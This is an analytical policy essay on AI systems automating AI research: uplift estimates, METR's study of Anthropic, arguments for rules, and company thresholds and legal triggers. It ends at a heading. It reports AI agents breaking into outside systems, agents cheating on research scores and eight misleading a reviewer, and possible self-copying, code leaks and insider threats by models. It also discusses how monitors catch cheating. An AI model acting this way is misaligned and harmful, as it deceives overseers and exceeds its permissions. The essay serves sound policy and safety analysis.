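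Data may run short too, though less so in AI research than elsewhere. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that checking a mathematical answer is easier than finding one, so a model can generate problems, keep the solutions that pass, and train on them. A similar method works for code. The method fails where there is no easy check, so AI might become excellent at making training faster while getting only slightly better at medicine or management. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common inference that superintelligence in every field would soon follow the automation of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

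### What the measurements show so far

Research uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up AI progress, with staff and computing power held constant. Uplift can be large without runaway feedback. If it rose to two and stayed there, progress would be twice as fast but would not accelerate further. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each better model raised uplift enough to bring the next improvement sooner.

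Cunningham and colleagues quantify this condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, those points must double research effort to keep the loop going, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made research about 15% more productive.

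The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies could not show that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold uplift, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

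The staff probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure is probably even lower than 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. The figure for the latest point is the one that matters for the future, and no developer publishes an estimate of it.

A second method gives a similar result. Older estimates suggest that one more point on the index is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the model. Even at 35%, a developer would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers for one more point to raise total research effort by 15%. The current share is unknown but probably small, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In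 a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026 had much better data than this. It found that the rate of improvement in October 2026 was double the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that about 80% of the increase was due to AI, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. If that guess is right, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI sped it up by a further factor of about 1.7. That is a lot for a whole company, though far below the staff's fourfold estimate. At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

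Outsiders can't check much of this, because the study uses Anthropic's internal index of capability and the public version leaves out data that the company redacted. Hyperdimensional reports another objection, that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models have improved. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute for experiments and for running agents could still have contributed.

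The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, gives clearer evidence on a narrower problem. Participants have made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's rough estimate that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of their time, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000, enough to buy about four such gains at the human price. The models made only small contributions, but they started from code that people had already optimized heavily, so most of the easy gains were gone.

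Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent in this position to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot picks the low branches quickly, but people still need to climb for the rest. The harvest speeds up once, and speeds up again only if the next robot can reach higher.

### Naam's criticism and the replies to it

In September 2026, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam made the best-known case against an imminent intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that agents can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability speeds up research less than the last, that further progress needs exponentially more compute and money,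 and that no acceleration is visible in the data yet.

Naam's estimate is closer to that of Cunningham and colleagues than it looks. With their 9% per point, the loop would need to be a little under twice as strong to speed itself up, but that result relies on the staff's fourfold uplift. With the factor of 1.7 that METR's guess implies, the same calculation shows that the loop would need to be nearly five times as strong, which is close to Naam's lower figure. The two measures of uplift don't match exactly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the dispute is about how much AI helps today.

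Growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns, which the model already includes as β, if AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, economists who share Naam's doubts, show that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last. That would be expected if people did most of the research, and it doesn't by itself mean that r is below 1. However, their model suggests that ideas are getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

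METR's later study is more direct evidence against Naam's claim that no acceleration is visible, at least for one company and for well-specified tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers Naam's doubts about what agents can do by pointing out that AI went in about three years from failing at four-digit addition to solving one of mathematics' most famous open problems. Patel thinks AI research is similar work, with plenty of easy gains for a system that never gets tired. The comparison works best for small, cheap experiments. A computer can check a formal proof at little cost, but finding out whether a new way of training a frontier model works may take an expensive run.

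Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be next.

### Three speeds a regulator has to allow for

Noah Smith, who published Naam's post, isn't sure that the debate matters in practice, because he expects AI to look godlike by 2040 with or without an explosion. The difference matters a lot to a regulator, however, because a change spread over fifteen years leaves time to notice and correct mistakes. The early months would look much the same in every case, so a doubling of the pace like the one at Anthropic could be a single step or the start of something much faster. Sarma and colleagues therefore look for policies that would work across a range of trajectories.

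The mildest possibility is that AI speeds up research only once. It takes over the tasks it can do, the pace rises, and the remaining bottlenecks then hold it at the new level. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, gave this as his cautious case in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* in February 2026. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had already shortened the gap between new models from 6–9 months to 3–4 months. Another step of that size could shorten it to 1–2 months. Three to six new models would then come out during a six-month safety review.

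Progress could also accelerate steadily, with each gain shortening the wait for the next while chips, data and human decisions prevent runaway growth. This could happen even with r below 1, because better models earn more money, which pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic feedback to be slower than feedback through software, and politics can interrupt it. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Under steady acceleration, a rule with fixed deadlines might work well for its first year or two, then fall further behind with each new model.

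In Ball's most extreme case, AI reaches superintelligence within a few months, or at most a couple of years, of automated research beginning in earnest. That would probably require the combination of a large initial speedup, an r above 1 and no serious shortage of compute or data. In a 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029. A tripling would be much milder than Ball's extreme case. Ball thinks an outcome between his two extremes is most likely, but he considers both extremes plausible. In the fast case, a legislature that waited for clear evidence of acceleration before drafting a law could still be holding hearings when AI reached superintelligence.

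## The argument for rules specific to self-improving AI, premise by premise

A legislature that chose not to wait for clear evidence of acceleration would still need a reason to treat self-improving AI differently from other powerful AI. Different writers supply different parts of the case, which has six premises:

1. **Speed.** Successive models could arrive faster than evaluators and legislators can respond.
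2. **Place.** The risk arises while a developer uses a model internally, so rules that apply only on public release miss it.
3. **Measurement.** Limits on training compute lose their grip if AI finds cheaper ways to the same capability.
4. **Inheritance.** Faults in one model's goals could pass to its successors and grow harder to detect.
5. **Oversight.** People may no longer understand the research they approve.
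6. **Security.** A research agent has an insider's access to a developer's code and models.

The six premises alone don't show that self-improving AI needs rules of its own, on top of general AI law. Each describes a problem, and a special rule makes sense only if general law can't deal with that problem or deals with it badly.

### Speed

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence that evaluators could fall behind. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's own index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training, one in July, one in August–September and one in September–October. METR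 worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, so Anthropic probably finished training two more models in the eleven weeks METR took to estimate the speedup.

Institutions could still adapt to a doubled pace, and evaluators can use AI to write and run their tests. The true increase may also be smaller. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on tasks that are harder to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup from the newest model at about twelvefold, but METR considers this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's.

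But several close observers had expected less acceleration than METR found. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team was surprised, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in this conclusion. AI can help an evaluator run tests, but it can do much less to shorten the time between a bill's first draft and the final vote.

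### Place

The public had never used the models that sped up Anthropic's research most. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. A regulator whose powers began only when a model was released would therefore have missed both the systems doing the research and the best evidence of what they were achieving. In February 2026, Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the automation of AI research would take place "almost entirely behind closed doors".

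A model can also do damage before anybody outside the company has access to it. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, describes how a model could run an unauthorized copy of itself on the company's servers, leak its own source code, or corrupt the development of a future model. These are predictions about more advanced systems, but none of these harms requires a public release.

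One objection is that some general laws already deal with this. As Ball explains in Hyperdimensional, the transparency laws of California and New York cover catastrophic risks from the internal use of frontier models, and both mention loss of control. However, these laws let developers choose their safeguards and provide no way to check in advance whether a developer follows its own plan. The remaining gap is mostly in verification, and it affects every risk these laws cover.

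### Measurement

Suppose a law applies to any model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. If software efficiency triples each year, a developer can achieve the same ability with a third of the compute a year later. A model that needs a hundred times the threshold today would fall below it in a little over four years. If AI doubled the pace of these improvements, so that efficiency rose ninefold each year, this would take about two years. Unless the threshold changed, the models exempt from the law would become more and more capable.

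If METR is right that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, training compute is already a poor guide to how fast models improve. But as Ball notes in Hyperdimensional, frontier developers have also enormously increased the compute they use to run models, which do much of their coding, experiment design and production of training data. A regulator that measured all of a company's research compute might therefore still detect an acceleration early. Some efficiency gains may also work only in very large training runs, and so wouldn't help a developer stay below the limit. But efficiency improvements also reduce the compute needed to run agents, so a limit on total research compute would weaken over time too.

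This premise doesn't depend on self-improvement. Every year, human researchers were already finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a compute limit would have needed regular revision even if AI had not contributed to the research. Automated research shortens the time between revisions.

### Inheritance

A model can pass a fault to its successor without intending to, and this takes far fewer assumptions than deliberate sabotage. Suppose a model has learned to prefer answers that sound confident, and its developer uses it to grade the practice answers of its successor. It gives confident answers slightly better scores, so training makes them more common. The successor then grades the third model's answers with the same preference, perhaps in a stronger form. Both models now share the fault, so comparing them won't reveal it.

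Current methods might not catch misalignment. After several of its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and it couldn't identify a single root cause. A company that doesn't know what caused a fault will have trouble keeping it out of the next model. The National Law Review reports one developer's warning that under recursive self-improvement, misalignment could compound with each generation until people lose control.

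But faults don't have to accumulate. In the same assessment, Anthropic found that one of them, biased reasoning, had become less common across its released models, and it suspects better training environments are the reason. Some direct evidence also suggests that a model can improve the behavior of a stronger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had skipped most of Anthropic's alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. Sonnet 5 could write new training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on a simulated audit of ten faults, including deception and flattery. The released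 Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's training, closed 72%.

This is encouraging, but people had already identified the ten faults and built a way to measure them. An agent has no score to improve for a fault that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues raise this problem. They also did not test whether the better behavior would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The two models were close in ability, two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result is weak evidence on whether a model could correct a far more capable successor.

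### Oversight

OpenAI warns in a blog post quoted by Mint that careless recursive self-improvement (RSI) could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI calls the break-in a preview of the risks of RSI, but not a direct result of it.

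Even well-behaved agents can produce more research than people can check. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude agents proposed 1,601 methods for training small models to behave better, far more than a person could check by rerunning them. The methods also became more complicated during each run, although the added complexity did not clearly make them work better.

People can still demand intelligible work from an agent, as the head of a laboratory does from staff whose experiments she couldn't carry out herself. Before seeing any results, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, data and reasons. A second Claude model compared the paper with the code and rejected it if they differed in any important way. For now, people also still make or direct the most important decisions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*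 (2026) reports a response to METR's study from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

These arrangements work only if the monitors catch cheating. After the experiment, another monitor read the agents' records and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. Most of those agents had retested the same model to get a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but cautions that future models may not. In that case, a person could read a clear, well-organized paper and approve the method without knowing what the agent had actually done.

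Two proposals are meant to keep human approval meaningful. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers understand the safety-critical details of their systems even when AI does most of the development. The National Law Review suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which requires brokers to name the people who supervise their automated trading. An AI developer could likewise name a senior person with the authority to pause a system and the knowledge to judge when to do so. It could also require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor.

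### Security

An agent that does AI research needs access to code, data and models that a company would normally show only to trusted employees. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, therefore treat automated research as a security problem that already exists, regardless of the pace of progress. An attacker who compromised a research agent could steal anything the agent can access, or use it to make small changes to future models. Those changes might be harder to notice than a theft because nothing would go missing.

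The agent itself could be the insider threat. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* about government agencies and their contractors, where a model may have access to classified information. A misaligned model could do harm with the permissions it already has, without needing to break in. The same reasoning applies to an agent inside a frontier developer.

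Many of the measures companies use against disloyal and careless employees would also apply to AI agents, so one could argue for simply extending the rules on insider risk to software. But employees differ from one another, whereas many of the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's internal platform may be copies of a single model. A weakness that makes one of them follow an attacker's instructions probably exists in all of them, so background checks, or a second signature from another copy, would offer little protection.

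The usual remedy, compartmentalization, also makes the agents less useful. It limits how much of a complete idea any person or place holds. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends it because a valuable research idea may fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, so protecting computers against intrusion isn't enough. The paper's first two security levels mostly extend ordinary company practice, while the third adds formal classification, controls on insiders and separated networks. An agent that can see only one compartment is safer, but it is less likely to notice that one team's result would solve another team's problem. A company in a hurry would have a strong reason to give the agent wider access, which is an argument for an outside requirement.

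### Whether general rules would cover the same ground

Three of these premises hold at the present pace of progress. Developers use their most advanced models internally before release, fixed compute limits weaken over time, and research agents have an insider's access. The oversight premise holds in part, since agents already produce more work than people can check by hand, but there's little sign yet that people have stopped understanding the most important research. The speed premise is true of evaluations that take months. Its stronger form, that a new generation arrives before anyone has understood the last, depends on an acceleration that nobody has observed. The worst version of the inheritance premise also depends on such an acceleration, because a fault that grows over five generations is manageable if those generations take ten years.

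General law is best suited to the premises that already hold, which is a problem for the case for special rules. A law can cover internal use, regulate models by what they can do instead of how much compute went into them, and set security requirements for research agents, all without mentioning self-improvement. Lehane, on behalf of OpenAI, asks for roughly this kind of law. It would apply only to the few companies with the most capable models, and would include common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. The National Law Review suggests that regulators could instead prohibit certain outcomes, such as a system escaping its permitted environment or misleading its overseers, and let each company show how it prevents them.

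General rules could still leave two gaps. Testing a finished model's capabilities doesn't reveal how much of the development work AI did, so a regulator could see a series of capable models without learning that people were no longer involved in making them. General rules also don't usually say who has to approve a model's successor. Closing these gaps calls for two duties specific to self-improvement, one to report how much of the development is automated and the other to get human approval for a successor. But neither duty requires a separate statute. Lehane's proposal already includes shared measures of progress toward RSI within a general framework, and a clause on human approval could be added to it.

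The answer changes if progress becomes much faster, because lengthy tests of each model could then be useless. A special rule might have to regulate the development process itself, for instance by requiring a pause when automation passes some level. Such a rule would be much more drastic, and the evidence that it is needed is currently much weaker.

### Ball's case against early standards

In February 2026, before he joined OpenAI, Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that it was too early to write standards for self-improving AI. He acknowledged that there were no security standards for frontier models, no testing requirements for AI systems engineered by other AI systems, and no specific legal limits on what a company could do with the results of recursive self-improvement. He considered these matters important, but he doubted that policymakers could design any of the standards well and thought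 their attempts would probably make safety practices worse. He also expected advanced AI to change what standards could achieve and what people would want from them.

The speed premise supports Ball as much as it supports his opponents. If models change faster than legislators can respond, a detailed technical standard will probably be out of date when it takes effect. An official checklist based on last year's methods could even do harm by taking engineers' time away from new problems. His argument is weaker against simple duties. A requirement to tell the government when AI starts to direct the training of its successors doesn't depend on knowing the best way to train them.

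Ball proposed private verification instead. He compared the situation to a country that requires companies to publish their accounts but has no auditors. Expert bodies outside government would check whether frontier developers keep their own safety promises, publish their findings, and help develop technical standards. Federal agencies would oversee these bodies. This might not need a new law, because insurers could refuse to cover developers that failed verification. Ball thought verification could be affordable because he estimated, using OpenAI's coding agent, that auditors charge public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average.

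A dispute that week illustrated his worry. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model since California's transparency law took effect. Within 24 hours an advocacy group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by departing from its own safety policy. The policy was ambiguous and there was no trusted body to interpret it, so people argued about it online.

Ball (2025) had proposed a more formal version a year earlier in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could volunteer for certification by government-authorized private bodies and in return receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball admits that these bodies might become too close to the industry, lobby against new competitors, or reduce certification to paperwork. He also discloses an unpaid advisory role at a verification institute and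 a small stake in an AI insurance company.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes this family of proposals because the verification bodies would compete for the business of the companies they judge, and a lenient verifier could attract more clients. LawAI prefers mandatory liability insurance, which would put the insurer's own money at risk if its assessment was wrong. Ball proposes something similar but would allow the insurance to remain voluntary. Insurance works poorly for the worst outcomes, because no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and none would have to pay if no one survived to make a claim.

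METR's study is a useful trial of outside verification, with mixed results. METR got access to staff, results from unreleased models and information about training and compute, and it reached conclusions that outsiders couldn't have reached. Anthropic then removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish defends this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. The concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public to trust METR's judgment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes professional auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information. Such auditors could report the full details to a government agency and a summary to everyone else, so that at least a body with legal powers would have the evidence.

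Ball's position in November 2026 is closer to his opponents'. In Hyperdimensional he supports requiring the largest developers to admit outside evaluators into their development teams, disclose worrying incidents, maintain strong cybersecurity and undergo audits. He also wants people to stay in control of successor systems, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about whether to restrict ordinary automated research before it becomes autonomous.

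In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that would be worth having even if automated research proves harmless. They want rules that target only activities with serious and irreversible risks, cost little, don't penalize cautious developers, and don't create a regulator that others could easily misuse. IFP, the policy institute behind the recommendations, asks Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The funding would partly address the speed premise without requiring a technical standard, because a government with its own experts could respond sooner.

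### Whether limits would also stop safety research

Developers use AI to make AI safer as well as more capable. They use it to monitor agents, find security holes and study how models work. Ball argues that reaching safe AI might be impossible without this help. The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows fairly concretely what a strict limit could prevent.

The researchers chose ten known failures, among them deception, privacy violations and susceptibility to malicious instructions. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small openly available model. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It then shared the result with the others and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy the behavior of a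 stronger model or use the test questions for training. The researchers threw out any method that significantly reduced the small model's general abilities, and kept one further benchmark hidden to check whether the improvement was real.

The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, on the hidden benchmark as well as the visible ones. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

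The comparison with people needs more care. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method did better on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. The researchers also got a single attempt, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

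A law that banned AI from training other AI without step-by-step human direction would have stopped this work. An exemption for safety research would be hard to apply, because little about the procedure is specific to safety. It needs a model to train and a score to improve. If somebody replaced the deception benchmarks with programming benchmarks, much the same agents would be doing capability research. Ball makes a related point about research into how models work, which can make them more capable as well as safer. A regulator would therefore have to look at what each experiment was for, and a company could describe many experiments as either safety or capability research.

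A rule requiring a person to approve any successor before the company puts it to work would interfere much less. People at Anthropic chose the failures, set the restrictions and decided what to do with the methods. The rule would have allowed all of this, including the experiment in which Sonnet 5 retrained Opus 4.8.

Unrestricted automation might still favor capability over safety. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days. If so, each test of a remedy could take much longer than 30 minutes, while programming skill is easier to score quickly. Safety research could then speed up and still fall further behind capability research. IAPS's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes a proposed strategy of "differential automation", which would steer automated research toward safety and security. If automation passed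 a threshold of severe risk, Fist and colleagues would go further and give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, partly because a government might carry out the policy badly.

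## Where a law could draw the line

A law that requires developers to report automation, or to have a person approve each successor model, must specify what fact about a system or developer brings that duty into force. Legislators would need wording for this trigger that falls between the broad and narrow definitions of RSI.

### Five possible wordings

They could choose among five kinds of fact, with wordings roughly like these:

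1. Activity: "An AI system chooses the data, method or design for training a model more capable than itself."
2. Capability: "A model could develop a model better than itself at AI research, given the developer's tools and compute but no human help."
3. Autonomy: "An AI system starts a training run, or changes an AI system that the developer uses for research, and no person has approved that step."
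4. Speed: "The developer's models improve at least twice as fast as they did before AI contributed significantly to research, and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase."
5. Size: "The developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year."

Activity and autonomy triggers depend on events that leave traces in a company's logs, so an inspector can check them afterwards. A capability trigger can apply before anyone runs the loop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested checkpoints of this kind. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that a model that reached a defined capability could not advance without evidence of specific safety properties. But somebody has to test the model first, and a weak result may only mean that the testers failed to bring out its full capability.

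A speed trigger needs a baseline, a second measurement and a judgment about the cause. Size is by far the easiest trigger to check, but it doesn't measure self-improvement, so it is best used to decide which companies must meet the other duties. Even then, much of a covered company's research can fall outside the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers models above those laws' compute thresholds. Its risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has released, but to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

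### The thresholds developers set for themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their 2024 baseline. OpenAI must then meet its High security standard. A model rated High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The framework doesn't require this for self-improvement, which is odd because self-improvement would happen through internal use.

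OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The evidence can be either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Its example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, so if that pace had to last three months, there would be about three new generations before the level applied.

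OpenAI also decides what is enough to end the halt. In September 2026, Astra became its first model at the Critical level, which it reached in cybersecurity, where the framework prescribes the same halt. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August the company paused many Astra-related research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation and set out stronger safeguards for release. In practice, reaching the Critical level led to a selective pause followed by stricter conditions. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, so the current wording may not last.

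Anthropic's threshold is lower in one respect. Version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet it. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" also meets it. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

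"Double" here means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, it multiplies effective compute by 9, so two years of progress would multiply it by 81. Anthropic (2026) first described this as compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers thought could mean doubling researchers' productivity, and reworded it five weeks after publication. Doubling researchers' productivity can differ a lot from doubling the rate of progress when chips are scarce.

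The word "expect" also affects when a company meets the threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold based on future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet it. A legislature could copy the word to make a duty apply sooner, but enforcement would then depend on companies' internal forecasts.

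Anthropic's planned responses include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats, ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review. It recommends more for the whole industry, including controls that even a company's chief executive could not circumvent, but doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature these policies share. Anthropic commits to delaying development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead, so its commitment would not require a halt in a close race.

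The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels for machine-learning research. A model reached the first when its use had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. The company called for stronger security and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use.

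These thresholds are far apart. METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic is close to the company's own twofold threshold but well below OpenAI's fivefold one, even allowing for their different baselines. A law that let each company choose its own threshold would impose very different duties on similar research.

It would also leave room for argument over wording. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist. It also says that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator when OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5. More concrete wording can be disputed too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that the company had to explain why the incident did not count as Critical in cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's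 rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) also reports the view that Critical might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system.

One remedy is to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a duty applies unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that showing a model had not crossed its earlier threshold for AI research was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Such a law would cover some models that can't really improve themselves, so it suits a duty to allow extra testing better than a duty to stop.

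### Six hard cases

The differences between the triggers are easiest to see in six cases: an agent that tunes the next model's training settings overnight, a model that writes 80% of the code while people review it, an agent that rewrites its own tools but not its weights, a system that trains a small model on its own, an automated safety researcher, and a loop in which a person signs off without understanding what they are approving.

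| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Overnight tuning; a safety researcher that retrains a stronger model; uninformed sign-off | Reviewed code; an agent's own tools; the small model |
| Capability | Any of the six, if the model could run the whole process alone | All six, if it could not or if the tests were poor |
| Autonomy | Overnight tuning; an agent's own tools; the small model; an unsupervised safety researcher | Reviewed code; uninformed sign-off |
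| Speed | Any of the six, once AI has doubled the pace | All six until then, including a fully automated but slow loop |
| Size | All six at a large developer | All six at a small one |

A rule on self-improving AI could easily cover too much. An agent that tunes a model overnight might do no more than lower the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, and ordinary software has made adjustments like that for years. Legislators could exempt changes within limits that a person set in advance. The limits would have to be narrow, because an exemption for "anything that improves the test score" would cover most AI research.

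A law should probably exclude code that people review, as long as the review is real. Anthropic has nevertheless adopted a wider activity trigger for itself. In November 2026, it promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Using the new model to write code for that research would break the promise even if an engineer read every line, but using it for safety research would not.

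The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström's (2026) *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* finds the promise hopelessly inadequate and considers a case in which self-improvement takes six more generations. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, compared with nearly a year and a half for six 90-day waits. The real delay would be shorter, because the older model can keep working on the next one during each wait.

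An agent that rewrites its own tools doesn't train anything, so a rule based on training activity would miss it even if the new tools made it a much better researcher. A rule based on autonomy would cover it, but would also cover every agent that saves a useful script without asking. A law could cover only changes that persist and measurably improve the agent's research. This would require testing the agent before and after each change, which is reasonable for a new planning system but excessive for a ten-line script.

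An AI agent that trains a small model unaided may be doing no more than a student exercise. A law could exempt most such cases by excluding training runs below a certain amount of compute. However, the agent could later use the same procedure on a frontier model, so a developer should probably still have to report any success that the agent could repeat at scale.

The automated safety researcher is harder to exempt. Claude Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was aimed at better behavior, but it exactly met the wording of the activity trigger. That trigger is therefore better suited to a reporting or approval requirement than to a ban.

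In the last case, AI makes every important choice and a person signs off on each step. This is the closest of the six cases to fully autonomous RSI, but the autonomy trigger doesn't cover it because of those approvals. The activity trigger still applies, because the AI chose the data. I think this is the best reason not to base a law on autonomy alone.

### Ways around the wording

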